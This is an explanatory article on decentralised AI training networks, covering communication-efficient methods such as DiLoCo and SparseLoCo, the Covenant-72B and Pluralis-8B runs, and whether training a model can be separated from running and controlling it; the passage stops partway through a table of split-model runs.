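# Decentralised AI training networks, and whether training a model can be separated from running and controlling it

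## What decentralised training is, and what the separation claim says

Decentralised training means training an artificial intelligence (AI) model on computers that belong to many parties and exchange data over the internet. Usually, a single company trains a model in data centres that it owns or rents. Start-ups began trying decentralised training on large language models around 2024. By March 2026 one of them, Covenant AI, had trained a model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the largest decentralised training run to date.

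Besides offering a new way to find computing power, some of the builders claim that separate groups can train a model, check the work, run the model and control it. They say this separation makes AI safer or spreads power over it more widely. Decentralised training also matters to governments, because most schemes for monitoring AI development assume that the biggest training runs happen in large, identifiable data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this assumption "increasingly fragile".

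### How a model is trained and run

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which start out random. Training adjusts the weights by repeating one cycle many thousands of times.

First the computer runs a batch of text through the model, which is the forward pass, and compares the probabilities with the tokens that really came next. The loss measures the error: it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over the batch. In the backward pass the computer then works out, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed a little. These slopes together make up the gradient. Finally every weight takes a small step downhill:

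new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the length of the step. Real training uses more elaborate versions of this rule, but the idea is the same.

The start-up Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B with outside contributors in May and June 2026. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that the model has 8.6 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens of educational web text in 60,000 updates, each using about 8.4 million tokens. The loss ended at 2.41, which means the model typically gave the right next token a probability of about 9%.

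No single machine can get through that much text in a reasonable time, so many share it. In data parallelism, each node (one participating machine or group of machines) holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. The copies would otherwise drift apart, so the nodes regularly average their gradients or weights. This is called synchronisation, and it is the slow part over the internet. In an example from *GPT@home*, an essay by Gensyn, another start-up in the field, each processor training a model with one billion weights must send two gigabytes per update, which takes at least 16 seconds on a one-gigabit connection. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which a batch takes 4 seconds to compute and synchronisation takes 60, so the processors do useful work only 6.25% of the time. Synchronising once every 500 batches raises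 that to over 97%, provided the copies can go that long without harming the model. In pipeline parallelism, the other main arrangement, each node holds only some consecutive layers of the model and passes its results to the next node.

Running the finished model, which is called inference, takes far less computation than training. It needs only forward passes. The weights stay fixed, so there is no gradient to compute or average. Kryś and colleagues point out that a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Much of the argument about separation depends on this difference between training and inference. Producing the weights takes a data centre or many contributors, but anyone who obtains all the weights can run and alter the model without those contributors.

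### One owner or many, one site or many

Writers on AI policy often use "distributed" and "decentralised" as if they meant the same. Kryś and colleagues propose to keep them apart. Distributed training, in their usage, runs across physically distant sites under one central coordinator. Decentralised training uses computing that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. They also sort training runs by the number of parties and the number of sites:

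| | One site | Many sites |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Grok 3 (xAI) | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| Many parties | No example, a hypothetical case | INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) |

A large company spreads a training run over several sites mainly because it cannot get enough electricity in one place. It still owns or rents every machine and makes all the decisions, so spreading out the run does not change who controls it.

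The lower right-hand box needs more care because the grid is based on the number of contributors, whereas the definition requires that there be no coordinator. That is much harder to achieve, and Kryś and colleagues say that no training protocol had fully managed it by mid-2025. Their example, INTELLECT-1, had many contributors but was open only to those on an approved list. Covenant-72B had no such list and was permissionless, meaning that anyone who met the technical requirements could join. A permissionless run can still depend on a centre. Pluralis-8B was also permissionless, yet Avraham and colleagues state that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". "Decentralised" may therefore mean that many people supplied machines, that anybody could join, or that nobody was in charge. So far the evidence is good for the first two.

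Projects pooled strangers' computers long before language models existed. SETI@home, launched in 1999, had more than five million participants scan radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, and Folding@home used volunteers' machines to simulate proteins. These projects suited the internet because, as Gensyn notes of SETI@home, participants could work through their batches without communicating with one another. Ordinary neural-network training does require communication, because each update builds on the last. Federated learning is closer to decentralised training. Phones or other devices train a shared model on their own private data and send back only the results, normally to a central server that assumes everyone is honest. The closest predecessor is Hivemind, a software project for training large models on volunteers' machines. It paid nobody, and anyone could take a copy of the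 weights afterwards.

### The claim in three forms

The mildest version of the separation claim is that those who supply the computing need not own the model or direct its training. This is already familiar from cloud computing, where the provider does not own the models its customers train. In the new networks, the suppliers can also be numerous, unknown to the organiser and free to leave at any time. Covenant-72B shows that this works at a fairly large scale. Peers joined and left while training continued to follow the organisers' design, and Covenant AI then released the weights under an Apache licence, which lets anyone use and modify them.

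A much bolder version of the claim is that many parties can train a model which nobody can run outside the network. It comes from *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), by Long of Pluralis Research. Long argues that volunteers will never assemble enough computing power for a leading model, so contributors need a reward, and proposes giving them shares in the model proportional to the work they do. But a share is worth nothing if somebody can copy the weights and serve the model from an ordinary data centre, which Long concedes would be cheaper than serving it from a scattered network. Nobody must therefore be able to obtain the complete weights. Long calls such a model a Protocol Model and defines it by two properties: parties who do not trust each other can train it together, and no participant or group of participants can extract a usable copy with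 less computing than it would take to train the model afresh. The second property is called unextractability, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) attempts to achieve it.

Pluralis Research's *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* explains how the shares would earn money. To use the model, a customer buys a single-use credential. The network absorbs it on use and issues a new one to the trainers, who can sell it. The company accepts that people may reasonably refuse to call such a model open source, but argues that openness about how a model was made matters more than access to its weights.

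Long's scheme is in tension with the milder version of the claim, in which people supply computing without owning the model. The scheme deliberately gives ownership to those who supply computing, but having trained the model doesn't enable them to take it away.

In the remaining version of the separation claim, which concerns trust, builders say that checking contributions can replace knowing the participants. If strangers do the training, especially for pay, some will send in random numbers and collect the reward, and others may try to damage the model. In Covenant-72B, a validator, a party that scores other nodes' work, tested a sample of contributions by measuring whether each one lowered the loss on small batches of data. Long would prefer a compact mathematical proof that a node did its computation correctly, but found no effective way to produce such proofs for leading models. The fallback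 is a deposit that a contributor forfeits if a spot check finds bad work. Both of the other versions depend on this one once a network admits strangers.

None of the three determines who controls the network. A network could have thousands of suppliers, weights that nobody can extract and excellent checks, and still take all its instructions from one company. Showing that separation leads to safety or dispersed power therefore takes a further argument. Long argues that the data and methods would be public and that changes to the model would need the agreement of many participants, so no single actor could strip out its safeguards. Long also names the main drawback, the "no-off problem", in which no single party could switch such a model off.

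### Who makes the claim, and why

Proponents give three main reasons for decentralised training, and the plainest is cost. Lidin and colleagues want to pool cheaper, scattered machines so that training no longer requires thousands of processors on a dedicated high-speed network, and Gensyn expects competition from such machines to push prices down. Long's concession about the cost of serving models suggests that this argument about training does not apply to inference.

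Another concern is the concentration of power. Long fears an oligopoly and gives the example of AI tutors: if most pupils learn from systems built on a handful of models, a few companies shape how a generation sees the world. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) similarly object to the structural advantage of the largest cloud companies and laboratories. A survey of alternatives that Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen published through the Decentralization Research Center in October 2026 supports the concern, finding that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training are the two layers that remain concentrated. It is less clear whether pooled training would disperse power. Long acknowledges that participants with more computing power would have more influence, and that owners of big data centres could join a network and earn shares like anyone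 else. Kryś and colleagues add that the largest companies can adopt any useful technique the newcomers invent, and expect those companies to stay ahead.

The third reason is access. Pluralis Research compares a world of closed models to one in which somebody could arbitrarily refuse people an internet connection, and it promises guaranteed access instead. But users in its design pay a market price for each credential, so the guarantee protects people from exclusion by a company but doesn't help those who cannot pay.

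Most of these writers have a commercial interest in being right. Pluralis wants to build models whose users pay the people who trained them. Gensyn promotes its own infrastructure for training on other people's devices. Covenant AI coordinated its run through Bittensor, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) whose community supplies computing for AI tasks. Toth and Oprisa work for Spheroid Labs, which is developing the BlockTrain protocol for training and serving models. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million, including $50 million for Nous Research, $43 million for Gensyn, $20 million for Prime Intellect and $7.6 million for Pluralis. That is little compared with the budgets of the companies they hope to challenge, but it is enough money that a technical report also serves to promote the company.

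### Six questions to ask of any network

We can test the claim by looking at who does what in a real network. The answers are quite different for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, both of which are permissionless.

1. Who supplies the computing? Covenant-72B expected every peer to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which is data-centre equipment. Pluralis-8B drew on 330 contributor nodes, most of them with consumer graphics cards, but it admitted only about 60 at a time, alongside 44 nodes of the company's own. The first and last sections of the model ran on company machines alone, and those two sections accounted for about 30% of the pooled computing power.

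2. Who sets the recipe and the data? In both runs, the organisers. When progress stalled late in the Covenant-72B run, they lowered one of the learning rates. Contributors could decide whether to take part and little else.

3. Who checks the work? Covenant-72B had its validator. Pluralis relied more on control at the door: a single service, the Authorizer, tested each applicant's hardware and connection and verified that it was running unmodified software.

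4. Who holds the weights? Every Covenant-72B peer had a full copy, and now anyone can. Avraham and colleagues write of their system that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". That was true of the contributors, each of whose nodes held one of seven sections. It was not true of Pluralis, which by the paper's own count kept at least four nodes in every section.

5. Who can run the model? Permission and ability can differ here. A credential system settles who may use a model, but anyone with a complete set of weights and enough hardware is able to, whatever the rules say.

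6. Who can change or stop it? The answer may shift over time. Pluralis could have halted its run by switching off the first or last section, and could expel a node by declining to renew its access. Covenant AI steered its model during training, but cannot recall the copies it has since released. Who ought to have this power is a separate matter, and an open one: *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, names users, technical contributors, safety researchers, investors and affected communities as candidates, and finds no settled way to divide it among them.

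## Training full copies of a model over ordinary internet connections

Ordinary data parallelism is hopeless over a home internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from a research group that tracks trends in AI, takes the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Suppose each node can upload 60 megabits per second, a typical speed for consumers, and uses 32 bits for each number in the gradient. After every batch it has to send its own gradient and receive the combined one, which takes

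2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds

or 8.3 days. DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, so it needed about 235,000 updates. At 8.3 days each, the exchanges alone would last some 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000. Using 16 bits per number would halve that. Getting it down to 100 days would take a reduction of almost 20,000-fold.

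Nodes can exchange data less often and send less each time. Both measures change the training itself, so the model may turn out worse than if it had been trained in a data centre. The main question about any such method is how much worse the model will be.

### DiLoCo: exchanging data less often

Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication) in 2023, and most later systems build on it. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out the method, which repeats the following round:

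1. Every node starts from an identical copy of the weights, θ.
2. Each node trains alone on its own share of the data for H ordinary updates, the inner steps. It normally uses AdamW, a standard method that adapts the size of each weight's step to that weight's recent gradients.
3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference, Δ, is its pseudo-gradient: the total change it has made since the last exchange, with the sign reversed.
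4. The nodes average their pseudo-gradients and use the average to update the old weights. This is the outer step, and its result is everyone's starting point for the next round.

Take a single weight that starts at 0.50. One node moves it to 0.44 and another to 0.48, so their pseudo-gradients are 0.06 and 0.02, with an average of 0.04. In the simplest version the new weight is 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46, which is just the average of the two copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the movement of earlier rounds into the present one:

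m ← βm + average Δ

θ ← θ − α × (average Δ + βm)

Here m is the accumulated movement, β sets how much of it carries over from round to round (0.9 in the experiments by Charles and colleagues), and α is the outer learning rate. The justification for this method is mostly empirical. As Charles and colleagues acknowledge, a pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, so there is no complete theory for treating it as one.

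The number of exchanges falls by a factor of H. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments used up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss of quality. But each message is still as large as the model, so with 500 inner steps, the 671-billion-weight example needs 470 exchanges of 8.3 days each, or nearly eleven years.

### The cost of adding nodes

Charles and colleagues trained models of many sizes with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo. They used the same amount of text for both methods and tuned each method's settings separately. With DiLoCo, the nodes exchanged data every 30 steps. The table gives the final loss of ordinary training and the percentage by which DiLoCo's loss differed from it, so a positive number means DiLoCo did worse.

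| Weights | Ordinary loss | 1 node | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Larger models suffer less, which is encouraging, since large models are the ones that need many machines. At 4 and 10 billion weights DiLoCo beat ordinary training, as the trend for two nodes had predicted. More nodes do more harm at every size. (DiLoCo with one node saves no communication, but the occasional momentum step seems to help anyway.)

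Reducing the loss by even 1% takes a lot of computation. Epoch AI equates the gap in loss between one node and eight with a 1.5-fold reduction in computing power. If every further eightfold increase in nodes reduced it by the same factor, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to produce an equally good model. This estimate extrapolates very far from experiments with eight nodes, and Epoch AI itself calls it naive.

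Part of the difficulty is that averaging updates from more nodes produces a smaller step. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, found that different nodes' pseudo-gradients are almost at right angles to one another, so the average of M of them, each of length R, has a length of only about R/√M. With 16 nodes, the outer step is therefore a quarter as long as each node's own movement, and settings chosen for a few nodes no longer work well. To correct this, they average the lengths and the directions separately and then multiply the results. For a model with 2 billion weights and 16 nodes, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6. The image score was 37.6 with eight nodes, so the correction did not recover all of the performance lost by using more nodes.

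### SparseLoCo: sending less each time

Quantisation reduces the precision of each number sent. Eight bits allow 256 different values, and two bits allow four. Sparsification leaves out most of the numbers. In its "top-k" form, a node sends only the k largest changes, whether positive or negative, along with their positions. Both methods lose information. Error feedback recovers some of it by having each node record what it didn't send and add that to its next pseudo-gradient.

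SparseLoCo combines all of these with DiLoCo. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, define it by four operations, which follow the inner steps. For node r, with pseudo-gradient Δᵣ and error record eᵣ:

eᵣ ← βeᵣ + Δᵣ

sᵣ ← Q(Top-k(eᵣ))

eᵣ ← eᵣ − sᵣ

θ ← θ − α × average of all the sᵣ

The node multiplies its old record by β (0.95) and adds the new changes. It picks out the k largest entries, rounds them with the quantiser Q, and sends the result, sᵣ. It then deletes what it sent from the record. Every node averages the messages and applies the same update to its copy. If a weight needs to move each round by an amount c that is too small to rank among the k largest, its entry grows from c to 1.95c to 2.85c and so on towards 20c, until it is large enough to send.

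The record therefore behaves a lot like momentum, since both accumulate movement over many rounds. Adding top-k to DiLoCo with its usual momentum gave poor results, so Sarfi and colleagues tested what the momentum was doing. In a model with 512 million weights, removing it raised DiLoCo's loss from 2.760 to 2.868. Letting each node keep its own momentum gave a loss of 2.759, which barely changed (2.761) when each node also deleted the largest entries from its momentum after every round, as error feedback does with the error record. They concluded that the error record could replace the shared momentum, which SparseLoCo drops.

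The comparison below uses the same 512-million-weight model throughout, trained on 10 billion tokens by eight nodes. With DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, the nodes exchanged data every 15 steps. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Method | Final loss | Message size | Exchanges | Total sent per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 2.69 | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,490 GB |
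| DiLoCo | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.12% of entries | 2.70 | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.78% of entries | 2.79 | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB |

When SparseLoCo keeps only 3.12% of the entries in each message, it almost matches ordinary training while sending about 900 times less data. It also beats DiLoCo, which is surprising given how much it discards. Results are worse when it keeps only 0.78%.

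These models are small, though, with at most 2 billion weights. Two-bit rounding also doesn't always work. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues compressed their pseudo-gradients to four bits, the loss rose by only 0.09%, but at two bits it rose by 32%. This is probably in large part because their published algorithm has no error feedback.

### The Covenant-72B run

Covenant AI, where two of the four SparseLoCo researchers work, then used the method to train Covenant-72B, a model 36 times the size of the largest in that study. It has 72.7 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all of them web text.

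In each round, every participant trained on its share of the text, downloaded in advance, for a fixed 20 minutes, which was meant to cover 30 inner steps. It then compressed its pseudo-gradient and uploaded the file to a storage account with Cloudflare, a commercial internet company. The validator, part of a scoring system named Gauntlet, chose which contributions to accept. All participants downloaded the accepted files, averaged them and updated their copies of the model. They never had to connect to one another directly, which made training over the open internet much easier, but the run relied on one company's storage service.

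Lidin and colleagues capped accepted contributions at 20 per round. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work each round and the validator accepted 16.9 contributions. Since each participant was expected to have at least eight B200 chips, a typical round used the work of about 135 chips, which would fit in one modest data centre. Over the run, at least 70 different identities contributed. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an identity on the blockchain can change hands, but it is a lower bound only if nobody held several identities at once.

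Participation was voluntary, and fewer participants joined than the organisers had planned for, so the run needed more rounds to reach its target number of tokens. The organisers therefore held the inner learning rate steady for 13,500 steps before letting it continue to fall. The run took 6,190 rounds, or about three months if every round kept to schedule.

The hardware requirement comes from giving every participant a full copy of the model. At 16 bits per weight, the weights alone take up 145 gigabytes. AdamW also needs a gradient and two running averages for every weight, and SparseLoCo adds its error record, so the total is several times larger. Each participant split this across eight chips and moved whatever they didn't need at the moment into ordinary memory.

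### Checking the communication figures

Lidin and colleagues state that their messages were more than 146 times smaller than uncompressed ones. SparseLoCo divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends 64 entries from each. An entry consists of a 2-bit value and a 12-bit position (12 bits are enough to number 4,096 places), so a block takes

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

Uncompressed, at 32 bits per number, the block would take 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits, which gives a compression ratio of 146. The ratio is 73 compared with 16-bit numbers, which are common in training. Positions take up most of the message. A perfect code could encode each position in about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that getting close to that limit took too much extra work.

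Together, exchanging data every 30 steps and shrinking it 146-fold would reduce traffic almost 4,400-fold, bringing Epoch AI's figure of 5,300 years down to about 15 months. However, this holds only if each node receives a single combined gradient. In Covenant-72B, each participant downloaded every accepted file separately, so its incoming traffic grew with the number of contributors.

The reported speed is hard to explain given the size of the files participants exchange. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds on average, with 20 participants whose connections reached at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Participants therefore spent 1,200 of every 1,270 seconds computing, which matches the reported utilisation of 94.5%. But the model's 72.7 billion weights make about 17.8 million blocks, and at 896 bits per block, each participant's file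 is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second takes about 145 seconds, and downloading the other 19 files at 500 megabits per second takes another ten minutes.

Lidin and colleagues do not reconcile these figures. To finish in 70 seconds, a participant would have needed to upload at 230 megabits per second or more and download at more than 4 gigabits per second. Such speeds are normal in data centres, where machines with eight B200 chips are usually kept, so the real links may have been faster than the stated limits. If the limits were real and nothing overlapped, utilisation would have been around 62%, which is still workable. The doubt is therefore about how efficient the run was and how ordinary the connections were, not about whether the training succeeded, since anyone can download and test the model.

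Prime Intellect's earlier run, INTELLECT-1, had an approved list of contributors. It trained a model with 10 billion weights on up to 14 nodes, using DiLoCo with 8-bit messages and 100 inner steps. The nodes computed for 38 minutes and then synchronised for 8.3 minutes, a utilisation of 82%.

The design would also be hard to scale to many more participants. Each of the twenty participants downloads about 38 gigabytes per round, and with a thousand participants each would download 2,000 gigabytes, unless the network combined the files first or accepted only a few of them.

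### How good is the model?

Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B against two other models trained over the internet and two trained in conventional data centres. The scores are percentages of correct answers to multiple-choice questions, mostly on school science and common sense. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
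|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI | LLM360 | Meta |
| Trained over | Internet | Internet | Internet | Data centre | Data centre |
| Weights | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
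| PIQA | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B is clearly the best of the three models trained over the internet. Consilience's MMLU score is no better than guessing among four options, though the test used a checkpoint from the first run of an unfinished project. Covenant-72B has mixed results against the data-centre models, beating K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two.

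Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU is due in large part to the data used at the end of its training, so it provides little evidence about training over the internet. For the last 1.3% of training, the data switched from web text to a richer mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. The model's MMLU score was 62.5 before the switch, below both data-centre models, and 67.1 afterwards.

The data-centre models are also old. LLaMA-2 came out in 2023 and K2 in 2024, and both are far behind the best models of late 2026. The comparison shows that a permissionless network can roughly match a good open model from three years earlier. It cannot isolate the effect of the slow connections because, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, the models also differ in their data, tokenisers and training recipes. Isolating that effect would require training the same 72-billion-weight model on the same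 text in a data centre.

### Large companies with distant sites

Google DeepMind has made controlled comparisons of this kind, but with smaller models and only on its own machines. Companies of that size want such methods because clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips are outgrowing single data centres (Shilov 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*).

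In ordinary DiLoCo, all nodes wait for the slowest and stop if one breaks down, which is a problem at this scale. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind announced in April 2026, removes the need to wait for every node. It divides the weights into 24 fragments. After each step, every group of chips (a "learner") sends one fragment to a central program (the "syncer") and carries on training while the fragment travels. After a short grace period for late fragments, the syncer can go ahead with those it has received. It gives more influence to learners that have processed more text. A learner that has been offline for a long time copies the current state from a healthy one and rejoins.

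In simulated breakdowns at the scale of 1.2 million chips, a system with eight learners did useful work 88% of the time. The company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares this with 27% for conventional training. The research paper also includes a fairer baseline, a conventional system that can continue with fewer chips after a failure, which did useful work 58% of the time.

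A 9-billion-weight model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored about as well as one trained the ordinary way on the same data. It averaged 68.0 on text tests, compared with 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 56.2. Decoupled DiLoCo also needs much less bandwidth. In a simulation with eight data centres, ordinary training of a 5-billion-weight model needed 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3, or 0.84 with its messages compressed to four bits.

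The team also did a real training run of a model with 12 billion weights, using eight learners spread over four regions of the United States. According to Douillard, the connections ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second and the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the speed comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning such a run in the conventional way would reserve far more bandwidth in advance. The run is better evidence that the method works over long distances than that it would be 20 times faster in practice. Even 2 gigabits per second is about 18 times the upload limit that Covenant AI reported.

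The run was distributed but not decentralised, because Google owns all the chips and the syncer holds the master copy of the weights. So a network's use of DiLoCo is not evidence of who controls it.

### Every participant holds the whole model

All these methods give each participant the complete weights, because an inner step computes the gradient of the entire model. Compression doesn't change this. The messages in Covenant-72B contained less than 2% of the entries in each pseudo-gradient, but every participant applied them to a full copy and ended each round with the same updated model. Someone who left halfway through could keep a working, half-trained model. If they could still download the accepted files, they could keep their copy current by running only the last of the four SparseLoCo operations, without training further.

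Reinforcement learning might look like an exception. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score best. Most contributors only need to generate the attempts, which is inference, and they can use a version of the model that is a few updates old. That makes slow connections much less of a problem. Epoch AI reports that for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 nodes in this way, with about four times as much computing power going into the attempts as into the updates. But to generate attempts a contributor has to run the model, so these nodes need its weights as well. (Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.)

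After the main run, Covenant AI turned Covenant-72B into a chat model by training it, without the network, on another 14.8 billion tokens of mostly conversations and instructions. Any participant with a full copy of the model and suitable data could have done the same, or trained it to behave quite differently.

Data parallelism over the internet therefore lets people supply computing without designing the model or directing its training, which is the weakest form of separation between training and control. Every contributor receives a full copy of the model, so any of them can run it outside the network. Preventing this requires dividing the model among the participants so that none of them holds all the weights.

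## Splitting one model across many machines

The usual way to divide a model is pipeline parallelism, which cuts it between layers into stages. Each node stores only the weights, gradients and AdamW running averages for its own stage. Pluralis-8B had 32 layers in seven stages, with six layers each in the first and last stages and four in each of the others. Several nodes hold copies of the same stage, so the network still uses data parallelism, but only within stages.

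### What travels between the nodes

Inside the model, every token is a list of numbers that each layer modifies. The length of the list is the model's width, which was 5,120 in Pluralis-8B. The numbers themselves are called activations. One training pass works as follows:

1. The first stage converts a piece of text into activations, runs its layers and passes the results on.
2. Each later stage runs its own layers on what it receives. The last one also computes the loss.
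3. The last stage works out how the loss would change if each activation it received changed a little, and sends these slopes back.
4. Each earlier stage uses the slopes to compute the gradients of its own weights, which it keeps, and a new set of slopes for the stage before it.

Copies of the same stage exchange weights with each other, but not with other stages. In Pluralis-8B, the copies averaged 5% of their weights every 20 updates while training continued.

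An ordinary pipeline stops when one machine fails. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) solved this by choosing a new route for every batch. Programs called trainers, which hold no weights, send each batch through one node per stage and give faster nodes more work. If a node doesn't respond, the trainer tries another in the same stage. If a stage loses too many nodes, some from a less busy stage join it and download the current weights from its remaining nodes. Training can continue as long as every stage has at least one working node.

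Ryabinin and colleagues tested this for about four weeks on 400 cheap cloud processors that the provider could withdraw at any time. The model learned about as well as one trained conventionally on 128 much faster processors. It had one billion distinct weights but reused them across layers, so it needed as much computing as a model with 13 billion.

Pluralis-8B uses a modified version of this design. Its slopes have to return through the same nodes that handled the batch on the way forward, because copies of a stage differ slightly between averaging rounds. When Avraham and colleagues let a one-billion-weight model use different nodes for the return trip, its loss was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 updates. Newcomers to Pluralis-8B usually had to catch up for 500 updates, or almost seven hours, before their work counted. The run continued through 607 departures. Many contributors left at once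 around update 40,000, but the loss recovered within a few thousand updates.

### Why larger models suffer less from slow links

For each token, a node sends one number per unit of width, so doubling the width doubles the traffic. But a layer's weights form matrices whose height and width both grow with the width of the model. A typical layer has about 12 × width² weights, and each token has to be multiplied by all of them:

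| Width | Numbers sent per token | Multiplications per token in one layer | Multiplications per number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 50 million | 24,576 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 201 million | 49,152 |

Doubling the model's width quadruples the computing but only doubles the data sent between nodes, so each node does twice as much computing for every number it sends. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law. Ordinary data parallelism doesn't gain this advantage, because its messages grow with the number of weights.

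In tests over connections of 500 megabits per second, processors were busy 32% of the time with a model 4,096 wide and 82% with one 12,288 wide, the width of GPT-3. Adding a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, typical between continents, reduced these figures to 15% and 60%.

Width alone does not let home connections keep up with modern graphics cards. In Pluralis-8B, a sequence of 4,096 tokens has 4,096 × 5,120 activations, or 671 megabits at 32 bits each. Sending them at 200 megabits per second, the minimum download speed for contributors, would take 3.4 seconds, while the typical contributor's node needed less than 0.3 seconds to process them.

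### Confining activations to a subspace

Activations are harder to compress than the gradients exchanged in data parallelism. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) explains that errors in gradients from different copies of the model can average out, while an error in an activation feeds into every later layer. In *Subspace Networks* (2025), Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues tried top-k selection, rounding and another standard method on an eight-layer model, and none of them worked at very high compression.

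Their own method restricts what the model can write into its activations. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds something to the list of numbers for a token. Suppose that list has only two numbers and every layer may add only multiples of (0.6, 0.8). If three layers add 4, 1 and 5 times that pair, the total is (6, 8), and the node can simply send 10. Ramasinghe and colleagues allow about 40 such directions in a model 4,096 wide. If the columns of a matrix U are the allowed directions, then

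message = (activations − starting values) × U

activations = message × Uᵀ + starting values

The starting values depend only on the tokens and their positions, so the receiver can look them up. The slopes can also be compressed this way on the return trip, because anything outside the allowed directions has no effect on the earlier weights. For Pluralis-8B, compression shrinks the 671 megabits about 100-fold, to 6.7 megabits, which take 0.03 seconds to send. Delay then matters more than bandwidth, and contributors with faster connections completed no more work than those near the minimum speed.

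The compression is lossless, as Ramasinghe and colleagues say, in the sense that the receiver recovers the activations exactly, but the model is more restricted than an ordinary one. Avraham and colleagues put the unrestricted equivalent of Pluralis-8B at about 12 billion weights, compared with its actual 8.6 billion. *Learned Subspace Compression* also objects that the original method is intrusive and needs a modified AdamW. Pluralis-8B avoids the modified AdamW by building the restriction into the weight matrices.

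In small tests the restriction did no visible harm. A model with 640 million weights, trained on 12 billion tokens, reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 12.53, against 12.61 for an uncompressed one. Ramasinghe and colleagues then trained a model with 8 billion weights on 64 Nvidia L4 processors in four cloud regions across North America, Europe and Asia. Some links carried only 60 megabits per second, yet training was as fast as when all the processors were in one region. Without compression, training was 13 times slower. The machines were rented, so the experiment didn't test whether the method would work on machines run by strangers.

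The paper first appeared under the title *Protocol Models*, which is confusing because Long's definition of a Protocol Model requires the weights to be unextractable. The paper deals with compression and does not make them unextractable.

### Runs with split models

A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. By that standard, only one of these four runs was long enough to produce a properly trained model:

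| Run | Date | Weights | Tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0 | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 5 |
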